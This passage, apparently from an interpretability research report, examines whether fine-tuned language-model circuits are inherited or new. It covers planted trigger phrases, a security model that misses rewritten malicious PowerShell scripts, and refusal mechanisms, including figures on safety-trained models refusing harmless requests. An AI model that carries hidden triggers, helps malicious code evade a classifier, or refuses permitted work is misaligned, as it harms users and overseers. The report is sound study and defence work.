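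The researchers also trained larger models (91 million parameters) to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Two of these models included a twist in only 12% of their stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had never seen a twist in training. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models reached 56% and 44%, and the comparison model reached 31%. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is only two stories. The loss is better evidence, because the fine-tuned models quickly reached a level that the comparison model never did.

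Reviving an old ability shows that it survived, but not that the new behaviour depends on it. For example, in the compiled model that learned to attend to b's at 10⁻², the counting of a's was easy to revive, even though fine-tuning had created the model's way of picking out b's.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger is a sequence of words that switches a model to a special behaviour. Its meaning is arbitrary, so ordinary text can't teach a model to respond to it, and whatever links the sequence to the behaviour must come from the training that planted it. The behaviour may still use parts of the model that formed for other reasons.

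*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless trigger in Gaperon-8B, a French and English model with 32 layers. The trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. The model's developers planted it during pretraining, so there is no clean starting model for comparison.

The researchers found three stages:

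- Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the pieces of the trigger at the last token. The strongest head accounts for about 3% of the effect and the top ten together for only 20% to 25%.
- The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a probe trained on ordinary French mostly classifies as English.
- The MLP block in the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. It handles ordinary French too.

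The probe would have missed a signal that the model's output depended on. Replacing the last token's residual stream with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers tested. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the hidden signal is at right angles to the direction for French, but that direction was poorly defined in many of these layers, so the intervention is much stronger evidence than the geometry.

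Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for attention heads shared by a trigger and its language in three sizes of the same model family. They found the ten heads most important to each trigger by comparing it with fake triggers of the same length, and the ten most important to each language by comparing contexts in that language with English ones. Each trigger had three to six of its ten heads in common with its language, far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared heads clearly impaired German output, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suspect that French is close to a default for these models because so much of their training data was French.

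Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing components rather than forming a new circuit. Such a takeover is plausible, but the finished model shows only that the trigger and ordinary language use some of the same heads, not which use came first. The claim that no new circuit forms is too strong, because the link from the Latin words to those heads must be new. Even in that link, some heads could be inherited, such as those that assemble word fragments into words, which would be useful for any text. Kulumba and colleagues also warn that triggers planted by fine-tuning may work differently.

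A circuit search that kept only components responsible for at least 5% of the effect would find the shared output block but miss all the scattered heads that recognise the trigger. If a fine-tuned model had the same structure, this search would make its circuit look inherited.

### Training the same architecture from scratch

Another control is to train the same architecture from random weights on the classification data. If this model developed the same circuit as the fine-tuned model, that would show only that the data were enough to produce it. A different circuit would suggest that the fine-tuned model's circuit depends on pretraining.

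Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues ran an early version of this control on BERT, a 2018 language model, in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). The table shows accuracy on three classification tasks.

| Task | Trained from random weights | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 49.5% | 84.4% |

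A randomly initialised network learned most of the film-review task from the task's data alone, perhaps through words such as "wonderful" and "dull". On the question task, the network trained from scratch did no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Comparing these scores is similar to the comparison that Zheng and colleagues define, and both compare networks' answers rather than the computations that produce them.

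Lin (2024) looked inside the networks in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, using a decision task adapted from neuroscience in which dots move left or right and are red or green. Each prompt gives the strength of the evidence as numbers and says whether to judge motion or colour. For example, the motion evidence might be 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, while the colour evidence is 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red. The correct answer is "right" if the prompt asks about motion and "left" if it asks about colour, because green means left.

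Lin trained one copy of GPT-2 from its pretrained weights and another from random weights. The copy with random weights needed ten times as many examples to perform equally well. Zeroing the attention heads one at a time showed that the fine-tuned model depended mainly on heads in later layers, such as L8H3 and L11H8, while the one trained from scratch depended on the first layer, where heads attended to the numbers.

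This suggests that pretraining influenced the route, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model inherited all of it. The later heads' attention patterns didn't look specific to the task, and Lin hypothesises that they come from pretraining. Ablating the same heads in the starting model could have tested whether they already had the relevant function. The study covers just one task, and Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative.

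Here, researchers have to compare what the heads in the two networks do and roughly where they do it, rather than match individual heads by their labels. The heads within a layer are interchangeable at random initialisation, so L8H3 in one network has no particular connection with L8H3 in the other.

### Dating a route by checkpoints

Saved checkpoints can show when a route first appeared. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a circuit search at each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia models. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Models of different sizes tended to develop the same ability after a similar amount of text.

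The date when a circuit appeared can be no more precise than the gap between checkpoints. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appeared within about 200 steps in a model with 124 million parameters. The run had 17,600 steps and 89 checkpoints, so if these were evenly spaced, they were about 200 steps apart and the heads appeared between one checkpoint and the next. Ablation confirmed three of the candidate heads. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, while removing any one of three false candidates lowered it by at most one point.

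Parts of the same circuit can form at different times. In the small model studied in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), two induction heads developed several thousand steps apart. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) therefore dates each attention link separately. It first identifies the circuit in the finished model, then finds when the average attention along each link first passed 0.5. This method helps trace a known circuit, but it can miss an earlier route that training later replaced, and attention alone doesn't show that a link affected the answer.

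The date also depends on the threshold for counting a component as part of the circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons that help Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number of neurons needed to reach a fixed level of causal effect fell from 555 at the first checkpoint examined to 31 at the last. The first drop was to 83 neurons, 70 of which had been in the earlier set. An early circuit can therefore be a more diffuse version of the later one, and a search that keeps only strong components may date the circuit too late.

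Accuracy is an even less reliable guide to when a circuit formed. With one example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B continued a simple pattern correctly only 17% of the time, but Wessel could already detect the circuit for it. Copying in that circuit's activations from a prompt with ten examples raised accuracy to 88%. Wessel varied the number of examples in the prompt, not the amount of training, but a checkpoint could also fail a task because its circuit, though working, receives too weak a signal.

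Researchers can test whether fine-tuning created a route by searching the starting model and several fine-tuning checkpoints with the same low threshold, then confirming the results with interventions. Gaperon's pretraining checkpoints could show whether the shared heads produced French before they responded to the trigger.

### Which tests would have been right

Researchers have not run every test on these models, but we can work out what most of the results should be. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical trigger that was planted by fine-tuning and works like Gaperon's.

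| Test | Wrapped counter | New selection of b's, old route intact | Trigger planted by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True origin | Counting of a's inherited, wrapper created | Selection of b's created | Detector created, output mostly inherited |
| Comparing lists of heads | Same heads | Same heads | Shared output heads, detector easily missed |
| Probing for the old quantity | Finds the number of a's | Probably finds it, though the answer doesn't depend on it | Finds no French in the middle layers |
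| Reviving the old ability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Doesn't apply |
| Copying early activations from the starting model into the fine-tuned one | New answer survives | New answer fails | Trigger fails |

Comparing lists of heads in the compiled counter would not show whether fine-tuning had added a wrapper or trained the head to select b's. The counter has only one head per layer, so the lists would be the same in both cases. Probing and revival can't distinguish the two cases either, because the count of a's survives in both. Nor can resetting the weights, since undoing fine-tuning's changes would restore the old counter in either model.

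Copying early activations from the starting model into the fine-tuned model distinguishes the wrapper from real counting of b's. The wrapper needs only the number of a's, which the starting model supplies, whereas counting b's needs a selection that the starting model never makes. For the trigger, copying a middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model into the starting model would test whether the starting model already had the output part of the route.

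An even simpler test for the counters is to change the number of a's in a string while leaving the b's alone. This changes the wrapped model's answer but not the real counter's. The test works because the researchers know which old ability might be providing the shortcut. With a script classifier, they would first have to guess the shortcut, such as the length of the script or the presence of one command, and then build matched pairs of scripts that vary it independently of whether the script is malicious.

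## A worked case: a security model that judges PowerShell scripts

Researchers knew the history of the compiled counters and planted triggers before testing them, but they have to infer the history of a released model. Fetterman's June 2026 study tries to do this for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, Cisco's security model, by locating the circuit behind its verdicts on PowerShell scripts and looking for the same circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evidence that the circuit affects Foundation-Sec's verdicts is fairly good, but the evidence that the model inherited it is much weaker, largely because the comparison leaves out important models and controls.

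### The pairs of scripts

The study began with 2,556 labelled scripts, about half of them malicious. Fetterman grouped them into seven families by indicator, meaning a command or option that often appears in attacks but also in ordinary administration. Fetterman then paired malicious scripts with benign ones of similar length from the same family. Of the 380 candidate pairs, Fetterman kept the 293 in which the model classified both scripts correctly before any intervention.

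Both scripts in a pair contain the suspicious command, so a model that reacted only to the command would classify them the same way. Patching between them therefore identifies components that use the rest of the script. If security training had built a new detector for the command itself, it would respond in both runs and patching would probably miss it, just as swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum misses the components that handle language. The design could show that the route for contextual evidence predates security training while missing a new route for the command.

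Two real scripts also differ in much more than one command, including their addresses, variable names and structure, and a head that separates them might be tracking any of these. Some scripts appear more than once in the 293 pairs, which contain 456 different scripts instead of 586, so the pairs provide less independent evidence than 293 pairs without repeats would.

Keeping only correctly judged pairs makes a fall in the margin easier to interpret. Fetterman describes the remaining scripts as ones that both models handled correctly. If so, the filter removed every case that only the security model got right, and those cases would be the most likely to reveal a route created by security training. There may have been few of them. On a subset of 74 pairs, with a prompt that asked the models to judge each script's overall purpose, Foundation-Sec scored 100% and Llama 95.3%, a difference of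 seven scripts out of 148. Foundation-Sec judged more benign scripts correctly but did not catch more malicious ones.

### The route in Foundation-Sec

An initial search pointed to several heads in layer 0, especially L0H11 and L0H9. Fetterman then tested a narrower route from L0H11 to L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4. Patching this route lowered the average margin from 4.71 to 1.10 and flipped 87 of the 293 verdicts. Patching those three layer-12 heads together with L12H28 lowered the margin to 0.89.

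The averages hide large differences between families:

| Indicator family | Pairs | L0H11 route: change in margin | L0H11 route: flips | Four-head bundle: change in margin | Four-head bundle: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | −4.84 | 20% | −5.05 | 16% |
| DownloadString | 43 | −3.77 | 44% | −4.12 | 51% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | −1.19 | 37% | −1.29 | 34% |
| IEX | 25 | −3.03 | 32% | −3.48 | 44% |
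| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | −1.92 | 47% | −1.86 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | −1.46 | 50% | −1.66 | 56% |
| -EncodedCommand | 7 | −1.41 | 0% | −1.27 | 0% |

Half of the pairs use DownloadFile, and their margins fall the most. Without these pairs, the L0H11 route's average effect drops from 3.61 to 2.40, but its flip rate rises from 30% to 39%. The DownloadFile scripts must have started with large margins, since most of their verdicts stayed the same even though their margins fell by almost five points.

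The evidence is weakest for -EncodedCommand, where neither intervention flipped any verdicts. FromBase64String lost about as much margin, but verdicts flipped in more than a third of its pairs, so the -EncodedCommand scripts probably started further from the boundary. It is hard to say more from seven pairs, but there is no evidence that this route decides the verdict for -EncodedCommand scripts.

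Fetterman also tested a five-head version of the bundle. The paper's key lists only the original four heads for this version, apparently by mistake. The fifth is probably L12H2, which Fetterman discusses separately. Including it hardly changed the average loss of margin but reduced the flips from about 87 to 78. In some of the ablation tests, though, L12H2 strengthened a group's effect. Both results make sense if L12H2 adds a similar amount to the margin on malicious and benign scripts. Removing it would then lower the margin, but swapping in its value from the benign partner would not. Fetterman treats it as a helper and leaves it out of the core route.

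### What the loss of margin shows

The patching experiment tests necessity, because its results are losses of margin on malicious scripts. Fetterman instead presents it as a test of sufficiency and calls the main layer-12 heads a "sufficiency core".

The benign activations were not sufficient for a benign verdict on 206 of the 293 pairs. Because the patch usually left the verdict unchanged, other components must carry enough evidence to keep most malicious scripts classified as malicious.

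The recovery scale runs from one script's margin to its partner's, so the L0H11 route's share of the decision depends on the benign scripts' margins too. If the benign scripts had an average margin of −2, the route would account for 54% of the gap. If their average were −5, it would account for 37%. Dividing 3.61 by 4.71 gives 77%, but that calculation treats a margin of zero as the absence of evidence.

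None of this makes the route unimportant. A handful of heads out of 1,024 had a large effect across nearly 300 pairs, and in six of the seven families they changed some verdicts. But Fetterman reports no baseline from randomly chosen heads. A general disturbance is unlikely to explain a loss of almost four points, though it could explain part of it, and other layer-12 heads might do nearly as well. One version of the bundle hints at this. According to the paper's key, it kept only L12H15 and L12H4 from the core and added L12H2, yet it still lowered the margin by about 3.3 and flipped 55 verdicts. (The key is wrong for at least one other bundle, so this deserves some caution.)

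### The case for inheritance

Fetterman ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture and the same tokenizer.

| | Foundation-Sec | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Main early head | L0H11 | L0H11, in 14 of 18 discovery pairs |
| Main late layer | 12 | 12 |
| Leading late head | L12H15 | L12H28 |
| Late heads in the main bundle | L12H15, L12H5, L12H4, L12H28 | L12H28, L12H4, L12H3 |
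| Flips on 74 pairs, smallest route | 24 | 11 |
| Flips on 74 pairs, broadest bundle | About 25 | 36 |

The two routes start at the same head and end in the same layer, but the leading head in that layer differs. Fetterman infers that security training concentrated an existing route into fewer heads and changed how the model interprets particular commands, rather than building a new PowerShell detector.

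Llama's route may be only slightly more diffuse than Foundation-Sec's, although the flips seem to support the claim about concentration. A broader bundle adds almost no flips in Foundation-Sec and more than triples them in Llama. But Llama's average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so flipping Llama's verdict takes a much larger change in margin. Measured by margin, Llama's smallest route already produced 79% of the broadest bundle's effect (4.87 out of 6.16).

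Fetterman also notes that the patch had a larger effect in Llama (5.45) than in Foundation-Sec (3.82). The two figures may not be comparable, because 3.82 matches the average over all 293 pairs, while 5.45 appears beside results from the 74-pair subset. The patch removed a larger share of the model's own margin in Foundation-Sec (about 81%) than in Llama (about 67%).

### How surprising is the overlap?

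The two layer-12 bundles share two heads, L12H4 and L12H28. Suppose that each search had picked its heads at random from the 32 in that layer. The chance of sharing at least two would be

```
P(2 or 3 shared) = [C(4, 2) × C(28, 1) + C(4, 3)] / C(32, 3)
                 = (168 + 4) / 4960
                 = 3.5%
```

The 3.5% chance is conditional on the agreement on layer 12. If the heads could come from anywhere in the model, the chance would be about 1 in 29,000. Even so, the 3.5% makes the evidence for inheritance look stronger than it is.

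The overlap depends on which of Foundation-Sec's routes we use. The route Fetterman considers cleanest contains only L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4, and shares one head with Llama's three. Two random sets of three heads from the same layer would share at least one head 26% of the time. The lists also have different lengths, and Fetterman gives no common rule for where they end.

The comparison with random picking is a bigger problem, because both models began as copies of the same weights and the shared heads might turn up in both for almost any task. In a smaller Llama model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the few attention heads common to the circuits for different tasks had general-purpose roles. If L12H4 and L12H28 are general-purpose too, they would appear in both lists regardless of what security training did. Fetterman could have checked this by running the same search on a harmless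 property of the same scripts.

L0H11 raises the same doubt more strongly. A head in layer 0 receives only the tokens and their positions, since no other component has run yet. It can pass on that a certain word is present, but it can't combine evidence from several parts of a script into a judgement. One would expect two related models to share such a head even if one of them had acquired an entirely new way of using its output. Fetterman also did not measure how often L0H11 recurs in Foundation-Sec, so there is no counterpart to the count of 14 out of 18.

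Recurrence is also weak evidence of importance. On Boolean logic problems, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports circuits whose components recurred across most examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. Fetterman similarly describes the discovery of the early heads in Foundation-Sec as a reason for further tests, not as final evidence.

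### A comparison with a true starting model

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates some of the missing controls. It compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on the task that Gupta and Gupta studied, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. When the prompt stated the false fact in one short sentence, the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models only 22% to 37%.

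Pandere and colleagues ranked every attention head in both versions and compared the top ten. Heads on both lists made up between 0.67 and 0.82 of all the distinct heads listed, far more than random lists would produce. The full rankings also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.91. The researchers then removed the five heads that most favoured the prompt. In the base models, this lowered the share of answers that followed the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, whereas removing random heads from the later layers changed almost nothing.

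Before looking at the results, the researchers decided to count an overlap above 0.6 as preserved and one below 0.3 as rewired. The PowerShell bundles share two of five distinct heads, an overlap of 0.40. Adding L0H11 to both lists raises this to 0.50. Both figures fall between the thresholds, so neither would count as preserved or rewired. However, the thresholds were meant for longer lists, and a single head changes the overlap a lot when a list has only three or four.

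Pandere and colleagues did not search for an unrelated task's heads as a control, so their overlap test has the same weakness as the 3.5% figure. In their results, connections also overlapped less than heads, by 0.39 to 0.61. But they compared each model with its actual predecessor and showed that the chosen heads mattered more than others in the same part of the network, neither of which the PowerShell study does.

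### Two siblings and an absent parent

The two models in the comparison derive separately from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Fetterman did not examine that base model or Foundation-Sec-8B, the checkpoint between it and the security model.

If both Instruct models contain the route, at least four histories could explain it:

| Route in Llama-3.1-8B | Route in Foundation-Sec-8B | What would have happened |
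|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Both Instruct models inherited it from general pretraining |
| Absent | Present | Security pretraining created it on one branch and Meta's instruction training on the other |
| Absent | Absent | Two separate rounds of instruction training created it |
| Present | Absent | Security pretraining disrupted it and instruction training restored it |

The first is the most plausible, because two branches that started from nothing would be unlikely to end up using the same head in layer 0 and the same late layer. Pandere and colleagues' finding that instruction training in their three families mostly changed the strength of existing heads also supports this. But both branches started from the base model, which might have had heads that were well suited to the job but not connected to any verdict. Each branch could then have completed the route on its own.

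The missing parent matters more for the differences between the siblings than for what they share. Fetterman says that security fine-tuning shifted the lead from L12H28 to L12H15, which is true only if L12H28 also led in the base model. If L12H15 led there, Meta's training changed the order and Cisco's did not. Comparing the siblings can show that they differ, but identifying which one changed requires the parent or at least another relative. The same limit applies to every other contrast in the study, including the claims about concentration and about commands whose meaning changed.

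Testing the other checkpoints would not be difficult. Cisco released the intermediate model in April 2025, according to its public description, *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), and Llama-3.1-8B is also available. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so they might not answer a plain request for a verdict. Kassianik and colleagues solved this problem when testing pretrained models on security questions by including five worked examples in each prompt. Using the same examples for all four models would make the comparison fair.

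The intermediate checkpoint would be especially informative. Weerawardhena and colleagues relied on pretraining for security knowledge, so any change in how the model understands commands should mostly have happened during continued pretraining. If the change appeared only in the final Instruct model, that explanation would be wrong.

The study's findings also may not apply to classifiers in general. In a blog post about the research, Cisco explains that Foundation-Sec was trained on security knowledge in general, not specifically on classifying PowerShell. Its training didn't directly reward a better circuit for this decision, so it was less likely to produce one. A model fine-tuned on thousands of scripts labelled "malicious" or "benign" might well behave differently.

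Fetterman did not copy activations or weights between the models. Because they share an architecture, one could copy Foundation-Sec's layer-12 outputs into the Llama base model on the same script and check whether Llama's verdict changes to match Foundation-Sec's. Copying the weights of those four heads would then show how much of the difference comes from the heads themselves and how much from their inputs.

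### The indicator sign test

The strongest evidence that the models treat a command differently comes from a simpler experiment, in which Fetterman replaced the vectors of the command's tokens with the average vector of the whole vocabulary and measured the change in the margin. A fall in the margin means the command was pushing the verdict towards "malicious", and a rise means it was pushing towards "benign".

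Foundation-Sec's margin fell in most families, as expected. Invoke-WebRequest was the exception. Neutralising it raised Foundation-Sec's margin by 1.13 on average and lowered Llama's by 1.60. Fetterman proposes looking for such differences in sign before releasing a fine-tuned model. The test requires only ordinary scripts and can direct security testers to the families that most need attention.

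The contrast is striking, but the family has only 19 scripts, and the margin rose for 14 of them (73.7%). If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 14 of 19 scripts would show a rise about 3% of the time, so one such result among seven families would not be very surprising. The average vocabulary vector also never occurs in real text, so part of the change could be a reaction to an unusual input. Repeating the test with the vectors of harmless commands would help rule this out.

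Llama, like the security model, seems to depend on the exact wording of its indicators. Neutralising the DownloadFile command lowered Llama's margin by 8.0, nearly as much as its average margin on malicious scripts.

The sign alone can't explain why Foundation-Sec is easier to fool, because removing a command that pushes the verdict towards "benign" should make a script look more suspicious. Fetterman recognises this and suggests a second, stronger effect, in which the rest of the script no longer counts as evidence of malice once the familiar command is gone. The sign test therefore indicates that a command's role differs between two models, but it doesn't identify the cause of a wrong verdict. In the robustness tests, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 malicious scripts that Fetterman had rewritten without changing their behaviour, while Llama missed none. Of those 19 misses, 15 were outside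 the family that the sign test had flagged.

### The proposed reversal before layer 13

Fetterman found that when Foundation-Sec missed a malicious script, its layer-12 heads still carried evidence of malice. The errors seemed to come from the MLP blocks of layers 0 to 12, whose combined output turned the signal towards "benign" before it reached layer 13. Fetterman calls this signal reversal. On the same scripts, Llama's signal at that point still favoured "malicious".

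Some invented numbers show how the heads can keep working while the verdict changes:

| Contribution to the signal entering layer 13 | Script judged correctly | Script missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | +2 | +2 |
| MLP blocks | +1 | −4 |
| Total | +3 | −2 |

In this example, the MLP blocks outweigh the heads' contribution rather than reverse it. Each layer's attention heads run before its MLP block in a Llama model, so only the layer-12 block could reverse the output of the layer-12 heads before layer 13 begins. The blocks in layers 0 to 11 run earlier. They can change the heads' input or add an opposing signal, but they can't reverse an output that doesn't exist yet. Fetterman found no single block that explains the effect and attributes it to many blocks together, which fits outweighing better than reversal.

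Ablating the layer-12 heads on a script that the model misses could distinguish the two explanations. The margin should rise if the next block turns the heads' evidence of malice into evidence of innocence, and fall further if the other blocks merely outweigh the heads.

Fetterman also trained a linear probe on the residual stream entering layer 13 to predict how much each of the four main heads contributes to the verdict. Across 206 malicious scripts in Llama, the predictions correlated with the actual contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. Fetterman takes this as a sign that the inherited representation is easy to read and suggests using the probe to monitor later fine-tuning. But the residual stream at that point is a sum that already includes those heads' outputs, so a linear probe should recover them fairly well in almost any model, whether or not the model inherited the route.

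Llama's activations also predicted how much Foundation-Sec's margin would fall when Fetterman ablated Foundation-Sec's layer-12 heads. The correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation between scripts. Some of this correlation may simply reflect the indicator family, which Llama's activations surely encode and which strongly affects how much the heads matter. Checking the correlation within each family would show whether it does.

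If Fetterman is right about the MLP blocks, the study's claim of inheritance applies to only part of the circuit. The study counts the attention heads as the circuit and treats the changes in the MLP blocks as learned meaning added on top. But a set of MLP blocks that pushes certain scripts towards "benign" is also part of the circuit, because it provides a separate route to the verdict. Security training may have strengthened an existing route or created a new one. Grafting those blocks' weights from Foundation-Sec-8B into Llama-3.1-8B would show whether they are enough to produce the push, and patching the same blocks within Llama-3.1-8B would show whether a weaker version was already there.

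## Harmful or harmless: several kinds of evidence on one decision

A chatbot has to judge whether a request is harmful, much as the security model judges a script, and then refuse or answer accordingly. Fine-tuning could have created the recognition of harm, the ability to refuse, or only the connection between them. Unlike the PowerShell study, several studies of this decision include the base models that the chat models came from.

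Refusals have no fixed label word, so most researchers detect them by searching the response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". This works better for chat models, which refuse in stock phrases, than for base models.

### The refusal direction in base models

Much of this research starts from a direction in the residual stream, computed as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that strengthening such a direction makes chat models refuse even harmless requests, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) recount in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Arditi and colleagues also found that the chat model's direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models' activations, so the distinction existed before chat training.

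Similar activations don't show that the base model uses this distinction. Harmful prompts mention weapons and theft far more often than harmless ones, and any model that predicts text well has to represent such topics. Only an intervention can show whether any later component uses the difference, as with the hidden unit that held *i + j* in the tiny network.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. Random refusals could not explain the base models' gap, so these models must have used some evidence of harm. The researchers could also make a base model refuse by adding a vector from the chat model's activations, so the base model could turn the chat model's internal state into a refusal.

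Together, these results suggest that some base models already have a complete route from recognising harm to declining a request. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training reinforced an existing mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a change this report calls reweighting the route.

Recent pretraining data may include conversations with ChatGPT, so a base model could have learned to refuse from another company's fine-tuned model. The model fine-tuned from that base would still have inherited the route, but this would not show that ordinary text is enough to produce one. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, and report that it did not follow the same pattern as the two newer models.

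The discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too* adds a result for Pythia 12B, another older base model. It refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. By itself, the second figure is weak evidence that the model recognized harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would also score 100%. To judge that, we would also need its refusal rate on harmless requests with the same prompt.

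### How a direction can move and still separate the prompts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the evidence for inheritance. It compares refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and two of its descendants, Meta's Instruct model and a separate version given only supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with either descendant's.

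The same researchers found that training barely changed the direction separating true statements from false ones, so a general scrambling of the activations doesn't explain the previous result. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as one trained on the Instruct model. The accuracies differed by less than four percentage points on all six datasets.

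A low similarity between the refusal directions is nevertheless compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that tracks harmful subject matter and one that tracks an intention to decline. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (6, 1) in the base model and (1, 6) in the chat model:

```
cosine similarity = (6×1 + 1×6) / (√37 × √37) = 12/37 = 0.32

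gap between the base model's two classes along the chat direction
                  = 12/√37 = 1.97
```

If individual prompts typically vary by only 0.5 around their class average, a gap of 1.97 separates the classes almost perfectly. The directions differ because the chat model's activations mostly reflect refusal, while the base model's mostly reflect the topic. Something similar may have happened in Llama, whose base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts.

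Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to its descendants. But adding that direction made the supervised version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with only 8% for the Instruct model. Adding the supervised version's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98%. The two descendants, trained separately from the same base, evidently ended up with compatible ways of triggering a refusal. They may have inherited a mechanism that the base direction failed to isolate, or similar training data may have created one in each.

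A model can also gain a new direction without gaining a new function. Joad and colleagues describe four distinct directions that each produce refusals in a different style. If training taught a model to apologise before refusing, the direction could change while the decision to refuse stayed the same.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

Directions don't show which components are responsible for the decision. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for the connection between detecting a harmful request and refusing it in six instruction-trained models. They began with pairs of requests that differ by one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items.

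They ranked attention heads by how much more the last token attends to the harmful word than to its replacement, and called the top-ranked ones detection heads. To find refusal heads, they computed a refusal direction from the models' written responses and chose the heads whose outputs pointed most strongly along it. They swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts in a pair and measured how much the refusal heads' contribution changed. The table shows this change as a share of the normal gap between the harmful and neutral prompts.

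| Model | Neutral output copied into the harmful run | Harmful output copied into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the models, the detection heads clearly affect the refusal heads in both directions. Copying evidence of harm in has a larger effect than taking it out, by a factor of three in Qwen3. The two columns would be equal if all the evidence simply added up. This pattern resembles the network in which either of two heads is enough, so other components probably carry much of the same evidence.

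Llama 3 is an outlier, although it responded safely to every plain harmful request in the tests. Chu and colleagues suggest that its route is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. They also found a much smaller gap between harmful and neutral prompts in this model, which makes percentages of that gap less reliable. Either way, a search for detection heads can miss most of the route in a model that refuses well.

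The percentages measure changes in the refusal heads' output, not in the model's final answer. A 60% change might turn many answers into refusals or hardly any. The researchers chose the refusal heads by averaging over whole responses, so some of these heads may help continue a refusal the model has already begun without contributing to the decision to refuse.

This evidence doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the connection, because all six models were instruction-trained. A head that attends more to "bomb" than to "model" might simply attend to unusual words, which would be useful for predicting any text. The base model could easily have such a head without linking it to refusal. Repeating the swap in the base models would help settle the question. Guanaco would be a good choice because it comes from Llama 1, whose training data predate ChatGPT.

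### Three training methods on the same models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did begin with the starting models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers
- supervised fine-tuning on answers preceded by a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

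The table gives two percentages for each model. The first is the share of 420 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, and the second is the share of 250 safe but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reasoning chains | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5, 6.0 | 34.3, 59.6 | 6.7, 42.8 | 1.2, 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1, 0.4 | 31.0, 36.0 | 7.9, 0.8 | 0.0, 31.6 |
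| Qwen3-8B | 33.3, 17.2 | 7.4, 62.4 | 4.3, 24.0 | 3.8, 32.0 |

Supervised training made Llama refuse 59.6% of the safe prompts, so it evidently learned to refuse based on cues that don't reliably indicate harm. Gemma trained on reasoning chains gave far fewer harmful answers than before and still refused almost no safe prompts. Even if all three versions of a model inherited the same representation of harm, training changed which evidence leads to a refusal.

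In all three models, every training method also moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's. The directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning chains. Resampling the prompts usually gave nearly the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.9, though the similarities fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

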